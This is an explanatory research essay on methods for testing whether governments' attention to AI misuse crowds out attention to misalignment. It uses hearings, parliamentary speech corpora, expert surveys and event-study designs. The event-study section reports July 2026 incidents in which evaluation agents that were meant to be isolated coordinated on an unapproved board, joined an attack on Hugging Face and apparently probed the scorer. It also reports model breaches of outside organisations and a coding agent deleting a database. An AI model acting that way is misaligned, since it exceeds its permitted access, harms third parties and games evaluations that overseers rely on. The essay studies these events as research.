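The study can't show how the hearings divided their attention between misuse and misalignment, because Leach wasn't trying to measure that. It gives representative quotations for each theme but doesn't report how many statements fit each theme or how many fit none, so "frequently" could mean 20 statements or 200. A researcher who wanted proportions could reuse the list of witnesses but would have to code every turn in the transcripts, including those that fit none of Leach's themes.

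### How one event can change a year

Six hearings in two years is an average of three a year, so a single hearing can account for a third of a year's data. Other committees also discuss AI, but counting their meetings requires a rule for what to include. In April 2026, for example, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on AI, which a count of only formal hearings would leave out.

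*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Dave Min's office, 2026), a press report on the roundtable, mentions concerns or questions from eight lawmakers. One asked about AI-generated pornography that uses a real person's likeness (misuse). Another worried that a model's own idea of "moral" behaviour might stop US forces from taking lethal action (misalignment). A third asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction" (cause unstated). These examples show that members raised both subjects, but not how often, since a journalist chose which remarks to report. Beall took part again, but in this report he warns that the country could lose its competitive edge, so the same witness may emphasise different risks at different events.

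On 10 August 2026, Casar, Ramirez and 17 other House members (2026) asked the Speaker to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. They were responding to incidents in which models had left their test environments and hacked other organisations, though they also raised job losses. The part of their request about the incidents counts as misalignment under the earlier ruling on agents that exceed their instructions.

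The letter doesn't belong in a count of speech, because its 19 signatories didn't have to give up any speaking time to sign it. Ro Khanna, one of them, had used his time at the June 2025 hearing to ask about testing standards and jobs. Requests for hearings are still worth counting separately, because they show demand that the committees may not have met.

A hearing like the one the letter asks for could greatly change a year's total. For example, a hypothetical legislature might hold five ordinary hearings on AI and then, after an incident, one with company heads.

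| Turns (invented numbers) | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Each of five ordinary hearings | 8 | 4 |
| Hearing with company heads | 10 | 40 |
| Total without the last hearing | 40 | 20 |
| Total with it | 50 | 60 |
| Median per hearing, all six | 8 | 4 |

The last hearing puts misalignment ahead in the year's total, although misuse led in every other hearing. The median doesn't change. A researcher should report both, because the total shows how much attention each subject got overall and the median shows how much it got in a typical hearing. To estimate uncertainty, the researcher should resample whole hearings instead of turns, because turns in the same hearing aren't independent signs of interest.

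### A model from 33 parliaments

Floor debates provide much more text than hearings and usually have no invited witnesses. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) studied what politicians say about AI and work, using 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The speeches come mostly from the main chamber of each lower house, and the corpus excludes procedural remarks and turns by the chair.

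Chueri and Törnberg first used dictionaries in many languages to find 19,411 speeches that mentioned AI, automation or related technologies. They made the dictionaries broad because they could remove irrelevant speeches later but couldn't recover missed ones. They then used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to select the speeches that connected the technology to work, which left 5,317. The model also coded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response the speaker wanted. The researchers gave the model the original text but not the speaker's party or whether that party was in government.

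To validate the results, a human coder classified 538 speeches. The model's classifications matched the coder's on whether a speech concerned AI and work in 97.8% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.95. A second person coded 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and kappa fell to 0.68. Reporting both results is good practice because the first measures performance on more typical speeches and the second on those most likely to be misclassified. But both test only the classification, so they don't measure how many speeches the dictionaries missed.

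The share of speeches that the dictionaries selected rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. Some of the selected speeches are false hits, so this share is only a rough measure of attention to AI.

The share of this AI debate that concerned work grew from 18.0% to 33.8%, so the share on other AI subjects fell. But speeches on those other subjects still rose from about 0.87% to about 1.13% of all speeches.

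### Replacing the work codes

A study of misuse and misalignment could keep most of this design. The first stage would still collect every speech about AI, with newer search terms such as "superintelligence" added. The second stage would apply the four codes. Chueri and Törnberg allow a primary and a secondary code of each kind per speech. A separate yes-or-no question for each code would be safer here, because a long speech might cover misuse, misalignment and an unexplained catastrophe, and a limit of two would leave one out. The model should not see the speech's date either, for the reasons given earlier.

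The work study's codes for responses are worth keeping with little change. In that study, speakers who saw a threat mostly wanted regulation or restriction, and those who saw an opportunity mostly wanted investment. The same codes could show, for instance, whether speakers who raise misalignment want regulation while those who raise misuse want more money for cyber defence.

The high accuracy might not carry over to misalignment, because more than a quarter of the selected speeches concerned work and misalignment is likely to be much rarer. If, hypothetically, 5% of the 19,411 speeches mentioned misalignment, there would be about 970 such speeches, or roughly nine per parliament per year. With a true average of nine, chance alone could easily produce five one year and fourteen the next, so the data would be enough to identify a trend for all 33 parliaments together but not for most of them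 separately.

Records of floor debates also leave out committee proceedings. A corpus like this one wouldn't include the June 2025 hearing, even though the US House is among the 33 parliaments. Rates from hearings and floor debates shouldn't be combined, because a turn in a hearing may be a single word, while a floor speech may last half an hour.

### Using ParlaCAP

*Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2026) describes ParlaCAP, a free dataset of about 8 million speeches from 28 national and regional parliaments in Europe. It includes each speech in the original language and in machine-translated English, along with the speaker's party and role. A separate file divides the speeches into sentences, so a researcher could compare speeches and sentences as units of analysis without collecting new data.

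A model has also labelled each speech with one of 21 main policy topics. None of them is AI, and the nearest is "Technology", which covers the computer industry and cyber security along with space, broadcasting and weather forecasting. Searching only that topic would probably bias the comparison by missing many speeches about misuse, because fraud, terrorism and cybercrime belong to "Law and Crime" and weapons belong to "Defense". It's safer to search all the speeches, then use the topics to see which policy areas each risk comes up in.

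The dates are a bigger limitation. For consistency across parliaments, the paper's examples use only speeches from 2017 to 2022, mostly before the public began using chatbots such as ChatGPT. ParlaCAP could therefore provide a baseline, but studying the years that matter most for the crowding-out claim would require newer transcripts.

The team's method for building its topic model would help with those transcripts too. GPT-4o labelled 34,800 speeches for about $100, and the team used these labels to train a smaller model that could process all 8 million. The smaller model did badly on "Public Lands", which had only 145 labelled examples. The team searched for keywords such as "national park" and had GPT-4o label the results, which brought the total to 924 examples and raised the model's F1 score for that topic from 0.30 to 0.80. Misalignment is likely to be just as rare, so it would probably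 need a keyword search too. The extra examples should be used only for training, since a sample chosen by keyword wouldn't show how often parliaments discuss the subject.

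## Testing whether misuse displaces misalignment

Counts of documents, money and speeches can test the gap claim but not the other two. Testing the shortfall claim requires an outside standard, such as expert opinion on how dangerous each risk is, and testing the crowding-out claim requires an estimate of what would have happened if governments had worried less about misuse.

### Attention compared with danger

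The study by Saeri and colleagues is the most convenient standard, because its 272 experts rated the same 24 risks that the document counts use. It was a Delphi study: the experts answered the same questions in three rounds from September to November 2025, and between rounds they saw each other's anonymous ratings and reasons.

According to MIT FutureTech, the main question was how likely each of five levels of harm was over the next five years. Experts divided 100 points among the levels, which ranged from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on a comparable scale. Experts answered once assuming "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations.

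| Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks (misuse) | 21.0% (95% interval 15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Dangerous capabilities (either cause) | 21.5% (95% interval 16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |

The 17% is the sum of the 9% and the reported fall of 8 percentage points, so rounding could change it by a point. Experts therefore thought a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks was about 1.2 times as likely as one from misalignment. US federal documents mention weapons and cyberattacks 2.9 or 4.2 times as often as misalignment, depending on how one reads the mismatched labels in the paper by Hung and colleagues.

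Suppose attention ought to be proportional to the chance of catastrophe. The right number of documents on misalignment would then be:

*A*\* = *U* × (*p*ₐ / *p*ᵤ)

Here *U* is the number of documents on weapons and cyberattacks, and *p*ₐ and *p*ᵤ are the chances of catastrophe from misalignment and from those attacks. *A*\* is about 91 if there are 112 documents on attacks, and about 130 if there are 160. The actual number is 38. For 38 to be proportionate, the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment would have to be about 7% with 112 documents on attacks, or 5% with 160. By this standard the shortfall claim holds, and it would still hold if the experts' estimate were off by a fairly large amount.

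### Why severity does not fix the proper share

Dividing effort in proportion to the size of each risk is a poor rule because it ignores what the effort would achieve. If another £10m would cut the risk from bioweapons by one percentage point and the risk from misalignment by a tenth of a point, the money should go to bioweapons, even if misalignment were more dangerous. The division is right when an extra pound would prevent the same amount of harm whichever risk it was spent on. Finding that division requires knowing how much each risk falls as spending rises.

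The second column of the table is weak evidence on this. Pragmatic efforts lower the risk by 9 points for weapons and cyberattacks and 8 points for misalignment, but Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so one expert may have pictured export controls and another a testing regime. They also point out that a risk with a higher starting value has more room to fall. They didn't ask which measures would work or what those would cost, and they describe their ranking as one of perceived danger, not a cost-benefit analysis.

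The definition of catastrophe also counts a cyberattack that costs $150 billion the same as a misaligned system that kills everyone. People who worry most about misalignment, such as Soares, worry about extinction, and many of them would place much of the danger after 2030. A longer horizon or a higher threshold might raise the estimates for misalignment relative to those for misuse. A higher threshold might also lower both, since forecasting tournaments that set it at 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

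The 17% figure may itself be unreliable. Experts rated only risks within their own expertise, and 125 claimed expertise in misalignment against 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, so the two figures come from partly different groups. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists may be especially worried about their own subjects and tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Misalignment was also among the risks on which experts disagreed more, because there is no historical record to base an estimate on. Some doubted that AI systems have goals at all, while another expert counted a coding agent that deleted part of a company's database as a small case of misalignment.

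How much attention a risk should get also depends on who is giving it. A government can leave a risk to others if companies or existing laws already deal with it. The experts rated both general-purpose AI developers and governance actors as highly responsible for most risks, so the ratings don't show how the two should divide the work. One panellist argued that only governance actors can efficiently stop developers racing each other and impose strong safety requirements. If so, governments should do more of the work on misalignment than its severity alone would suggest.

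A threshold might be a better standard than a ratio. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and probably require action. Under business as usual, misalignment is well above that threshold, and so is the risk from weapons and cyberattacks, so each would need serious measures however much attention the other received. With pragmatic efforts, misalignment drops just below the threshold, while weapons and cyberattacks stay above it. The 10% threshold is a convention, though, and a small change in the definition of catastrophe could move either risk across it.

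### Why a falling share proves little

Even a clear shortfall in attention to misalignment would not show that attention to misuse had caused it. People most often cite misalignment's falling share of mentions as evidence, but several different histories can produce that fall. In this invented example, misuse starts at 100 mentions and misalignment at 20.

| Invented numbers | Misuse | Misalignment | Misalignment's share of the two | Log ratio |
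|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 20 | 17% | −1.61 |
| Second year, if both grow | 200 | 30 | 13% | −1.90 |
| Second year, if only misalignment changes | 100 | 15 | 13% | −1.90 |
| Second year, if both shrink | 80 | 12 | 13% | −1.90 |

Misalignment's share falls from 17% to 13% in all three cases, but its count rises by half in the case where both subjects grow and falls in the other two.

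Misuse could have crowded out misalignment, in the sense used here, only in the growing case, because that is the only one of the three in which misuse received more attention. If misuse had stayed at 100 mentions, misalignment might have reached 40, and the extra attention to misuse would then have reduced mentions of misalignment by 10. Crowding out is therefore possible even when mentions of misalignment rise, and a fall in misalignment's share isn't enough to establish it.

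The last column is the natural logarithm of misalignment mentions divided by misuse mentions. Its advantage is that it splits into the growth of each subject:

change in log ratio = ln(30/20) − ln(200/100) = 0.41 − 0.69 ≈ −0.29

A log ratio also doesn't depend on the rest of the corpus, so adding 500 passages about jobs wouldn't change it. And it has no upper or lower limit, whereas a share must be between 0% and 100%. This matters for regression because a straight line fitted to a small, shrinking share will eventually predict a negative share.

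### Modelling shares over time

Andrew Philips, Amanda Rutherford and Guy Whitten built a method around log ratios in *Dynamic Pie* (2016), for shares of a whole that change over time. The researcher picks one category as a baseline and takes the log ratio of every other category to it. With misuse, misalignment and all other AI risks, and the last as the baseline, there are two:

*y*₁ = ln(misuse / other) and *y*₂ = ln(misalignment / other)

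Each log ratio gets its own equation. A common form is:

Δ*y*ₜ = *α* + *φy*ₜ₋₁ + *β*Δ*x*ₜ + *γx*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ

Δ*y*ₜ is the change in the log ratio during period *t*, and *x* is an outside influence, such as the number of AI-assisted frauds that the police report. The coefficient *β* measures the immediate effect of a change in *x*. If *φ* is negative, the log ratio returns towards its normal level after a disturbance, and −*γ*/*φ* gives the lasting effect of a permanent change in *x*. The researcher estimates the equations together, because the same unexpected event can affect both ratios, and then converts the predictions back into shares that add up to 100%.

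The conversion makes it easy to see when misalignment's share has fallen only because misuse grew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse has 40% of the text about AI risk, misalignment 20% and other risks 40%. A wave of fraud then raises *y*₁ by 0.5 and leaves *y*₂ unchanged. The new shares are about 52%, 16% and 32%. Misalignment's share falls by four points, but in the same proportion as the combined share of bias, jobs and all other risks. This is no sign that misuse is displacing misalignment in particular, whereas a fall in *y*₂ would be.

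Log ratios are a problem for rare subjects because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The 38 federal documents on misalignment are spread over 73 calendar months, so at least 35 of those months have none. Researchers often add a small number to every count, but the result can then depend heavily on the number chosen. In a month with eight documents on misuse and none on misalignment, adding 0.5 to each count gives a log ratio of misalignment to misuse of −2.8, while adding 0.1 gives −4.4. Combining months into years or using a larger corpus is safer.

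The researcher has to model the counts as well, because shares and log ratios discard the totals. A simple version is:

ln E(*A*ₜ) = *a* + *bx*ₜ + *c* ln *T*ₜ

E(*A*ₜ) is the expected number of passages on misalignment, *x* is the same outside influence as before, and *T* is the total amount of text the government published on all subjects. If *b* is negative, the number of passages on misalignment fell when fraud rose. If *b* is close to zero and the log ratio of misalignment to misuse fell, attention to misuse simply grew faster. A positive *b* with a falling log ratio would mean that attention to misuse also raised attention to misalignment, though by a smaller proportion.

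The count of misuse passages is a poor choice for *x* because attention to misuse and attention to misalignment share causes. Swoboda and colleagues find the same problem in the claim that talk of existential risk brought money into AI. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while that talk was spreading, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. A product launch like that could also lead officials to write more about both misuse and misalignment, and the resulting positive correlation could hide competition between the two.

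### Fixed room or shared attention

Jian-Hua Zhu's *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992) offers one reason to expect competition, a zero-sum theory of agenda-setting. In this theory, the news media and the public can attend to only so much at once, so one issue rises at the expense of others. Zhu tested it on three American issues of the early 1990s, the Persian Gulf War, the recession and the federal budget deficit, and found evidence that they competed for attention.

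The rival view is that attention to one risk can bring another onto the agenda. An official who first hears about AI from a briefing on bioweapons may hire technical staff to test models for that risk. Those staff can also test for deception, and will probably tell the official what they find. Ngo's point about overlapping technical work makes this more plausible for misuse and misalignment than for issues such as a war and a recession.

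Research on environmental news suggests that both views can be right. Monika Djerf-Pierre studied decades of Swedish television news in two 2012 papers. In one, she found that subjects such as war and the economy crowded out the environment. In the other, she found that more attention to one environmental problem tended to come with more attention to others. If attention to AI risks follows the same pattern, coverage of misuse and misalignment would tend to rise together, and subjects outside AI would displace both.

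The views make different predictions about what happens after a shock that raises attention to misuse.

| After attention to misuse rises | Fixed room for AI risk | One risk brings another | No connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages on misalignment | Fall, unless other AI risks lose out instead | Rise | Stay on trend |
| All passages on AI risk | Stay about the same | Rise by more than misuse does | Rise by as much as misuse does |
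| Misalignment's share | Falls, with the same exception | Could go either way | Falls |

A fall in misalignment's share is compatible with every column, so it can't distinguish between them. The total is more informative, but people seldom report it.

"Room" also needs a definition. A legislature might have fixed room for all subjects together but flexible room for AI, in which case misuse and misalignment could both gain attention while farming or transport lost it. In the 33 parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, speeches about AI and work multiplied between 2023 and 2026, and speeches about other AI subjects also became more common. This is evidence against fixed room for AI in floor debates during those years. A two-hour hearing on AI does have fixed room, because it can't take time from other subjects. A researcher might find that misuse and misalignment compete for attention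 within hearings but reinforce each other over several years, and both findings could be correct.

### Evidence on the opposite complaint

Nobody seems to have run such a test on misuse and misalignment, but there is evidence on a related complaint, that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues attribute this complaint to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, the philosopher David Thorstad and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, among others. Swoboda and colleagues argue that even if the talk did attract investment, this wouldn't necessarily be a distraction, since the money could also pay for work on present problems.

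Erich Grunewald looked for signs of distraction in *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023). He compared five kinds of evidence:

- policies that governments adopted after existential risk became prominent
- how often people searched online for the subjects concerned
- the Twitter followings of people who campaign about present harms
- the funding of organisations that work on those harms
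- the history of environmentalism, where a distant threat and present ones also coexist

He concluded that attention to existential risk had probably not reduced attention to present harms so far, though he considered none of the five conclusive alone. He mostly compared attention before and after the talk of extinction. ChatGPT had made every AI subject more popular, so searches about bias could have held steady or grown in 2023 and still been lower than they would have been without that talk.

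Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi avoided that problem with experiments. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025) reports three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and the UK. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various risks. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, differences between the groups came from the headlines or from chance, not from events in the news. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people were much more worried about the immediate harms.

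This is good evidence against one psychological version of the complaint, in which hearing about one danger makes people care less about another. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a participant can give two risks the highest rating, whereas a committee chair with limited time has to choose between them. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, and a ministry that spends three years building a biosecurity programme may respond differently.

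Both studies also separate existential risk from other AI risks, rather than misuse from misalignment, and "existential risk" usually includes some misuse. Swoboda and colleagues, for example, describe two routes to extinction, one through accidents and misuse such as engineered pathogens, and the other through systems with goals of their own. Grunewald's and Hoes and Gilardi's results could therefore hold even if misuse were displacing misalignment within discussions of existential risk.

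Another difference is that these studies test whether an unfamiliar, speculative danger displaces familiar ones, while the claim about misuse and misalignment is that a familiar danger displaces an unfamiliar one. That seems easier, because people who already worry about biased hiring software have reasons to keep worrying after they read about extinction. An official who has only just heard of misalignment may have fewer reasons to stay concerned about it when the next ransomware attack arrives.

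A survey experiment could test the claim more directly by asking legislative staff to divide ten hours of committee time among AI misuse, AI misalignment and several subjects unrelated to AI. Half would first read about an AI-assisted bioweapon plot. The unrelated subjects are needed because if staff could choose only between misuse and misalignment, every hour for one would have to come from the other. If answers typically varied by about two hours (an invented figure), detecting a loss of half an hour for misalignment would take about 250 staff in each group. Recruiting that many would be difficult, but probably possible across several countries.

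### An event study of the July 2026 incidents

An event study uses a real shock instead. It compares the change in a series after a dated event with the change in other series that the event should not have affected. The incidents of July 2026 are an obvious candidate because they were sudden and governments clearly noticed them.

Between 11 and 13 July, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and about 700 joined the attack.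 METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

Under the earlier ruling on agents that exceed their instructions, the attack on Hugging Face was misalignment. Testing the crowding-out claim requires a shock that raises attention to misuse for reasons unrelated to misalignment, so the incidents can't provide that test. They can still show whether a burst of attention to misalignment takes attention away from misuse, such as fraud and deepfakes, and whether officials recognise misalignment when it happens or treat it as ordinary hacking. If officials treat it as hacking, concern about cyberattacks could take attention that misalignment would otherwise have received, which is close to the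 crowding out that people complain about.

**Comparison series.** A good comparison subject would have followed the same trend as misalignment if the incidents had not happened, and the incidents themselves should have left it alone. AI and copyright is a reasonable choice. Fraud is a bad one, because it might lose attention to the incidents, and that loss would make the rise in misalignment look larger than it was. Using several subjects and reporting each result separately gives some protection against one bad choice. The researcher should also check that they moved roughly in step with misalignment in earlier months. With one comparison subject, the estimated effect is:

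effect = (*A*ₐfter / *A*before) / (*C*ₐfter / *C*before)

*A* is the rate of passages on the subject of interest, and *C* is the rate for the comparison subject. An effect of 1 means no change relative to the comparison subject.

| Passages per sitting week (invented numbers) | Before | After | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and copyright (comparison) | 10 | 12 | × 1.2 | |
| Misalignment | 4 | 10 | × 2.5 | 2.1 |
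| AI-assisted fraud and deepfakes | 12 | 9 | × 0.75 | 0.63 |
| AI and cyberattacks, cause unstated | 6 | 24 | × 4 | 3.3 |

In this example, attention to misalignment roughly doubled relative to copyright, and attention to fraud and deepfakes fell by more than a third. That pattern would suggest the incidents displaced some attention to misuse.

**Cybersecurity labels.** The result could go wrong in the last row. The codebook puts a minister's promise of stronger networks there if it doesn't mention how the attack happened, but a less careful coder would call it misuse. If 12 of the 24 cyberattack passages refer to the July incidents, moving them to misalignment raises its rate from 10 to 22 and its effect from 2.1 to 4.6. Both sets of figures are worth publishing, because the lower ones measure attention to misalignment as a subject and the higher ones also include attention to the incidents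 it caused.

Coders can make this possible by flagging every passage that refers to the incidents, however they code it. The share of flagged passages that describe agents exceeding their instructions would be worth reporting too, because it would show whether officials mostly understood the incidents as misalignment (if it were 80%, for example) or as a cybersecurity issue (if it were 10%). Coders need to take more care with Anthropic's cases than with OpenAI's, because a passage that attributes the breaches only to badly configured tests describes human error, which the codebook excludes from both categories.

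**Time windows.** An event's date should be the day officials could first have known about it, so Anthropic's breaches belong to 30 July even though some happened in April. The second half of July is ambiguous because people knew about the attack on Hugging Face before they knew AI agents had carried it out. The simplest solution is to end the "before" period on 15 July and start the "after" period on 31 July.

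Many legislatures then recess for much of August, so a count by calendar week would show a sharp drop in attention just after the incidents. Counting per sitting week, and comparing with the same weeks of earlier years, corrects for most of this. Different kinds of attention need different windows. Letters can appear within days, as the one from 19 House members did on 10 August. Hearings and debates need at least the autumn session. Budgets and laws may need a year or two, and by then other events will have affected them. Researchers should record any later incident within a window as a separate event. The US order of 29 September to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" falls within the autumn window, so searches have to include both terms.

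July 2026 is a single event, and attention jumps for many reasons, so the measured effect could be due to chance. A researcher can check this by repeating the calculation as if the incidents had happened in each of 100 earlier weeks. If 30 of those weeks give an effect at least as large, the July result isn't remarkable. A stronger design would add other events, including the misuse shocks needed to test the main claim. The researcher could list every AI-assisted crime above a certain cost since 2023, fix that list before looking at any measure of attention, and average the change in attention to misalignment after each crime. Choosing the events afterwards would make it easy to find whatever pattern the researcher was looking for.

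### What rare data can detect

All of these methods need enough data, and official text about misalignment is scarce. The 38 documents that Hung and colleagues found in just over six years average about six a year. If the underlying rate is six, chance alone would produce three or fewer in about 15% of years, so a year with three documents is weak evidence of a change.

Suppose that attention halves, to three documents a year. At the usual 5% significance level, even a researcher who knew the old rate exactly would need to see one document or none in a year to rule out chance. At the new rate, that happens in only 20% of years. The test's statistical power, meaning its chance of detecting a real change, is therefore 20%, while researchers usually want at least 80%.

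| Documents expected at the old rate | Years of data at six a year | Chance of detecting a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 20% |
| 12 | 2 | 45% |
| 18 | 3 | 59% |
| 24 | 4 | 77% |
| 30 | 5 | 88% |

These figures are optimistic because they treat the old rate as known exactly. That rate is based on only 38 documents, a count subject to chance, and allowing for this raises the wait to about nine years. Bills that appear twice and defence acts split into many entries make the wait longer, since such documents don't arrive independently. Errors by the language model that scored the documents add more noise.

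Changes in attention to misuse are easier to detect in the same corpus. It has 112 documents on weapons and cyberattacks, or about 18 a year, which gives about a 59% chance of noticing a halving within a year, three times the chance for misalignment. Even if attention to both subjects responded equally to events, a researcher would more often find a significant response for misuse, and might wrongly conclude that governments react to misuse and ignore misalignment.

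Floor debates offer more data. If 5% of the AI speeches that Chueri and Törnberg collected mentioned misalignment (an invented share), the 33 parliaments together would produce about 24 such speeches a month. If the speeches were independent, comparing the three months before an event with the three months after would have about a 93% chance of detecting a halving. They aren't independent, because one debate can produce several, and if they came in groups of three, that chance would drop to about 50%. A fall of a quarter, which may be a more realistic size for crowding out, would usually go undetected even if the speeches were independent.

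A result that isn't significant doesn't rule out crowding out. If misalignment appeared in six documents one year and three the next, the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of nearly 90% to a doubling. Reporting that interval would give readers much more information than the words "no significant effect".
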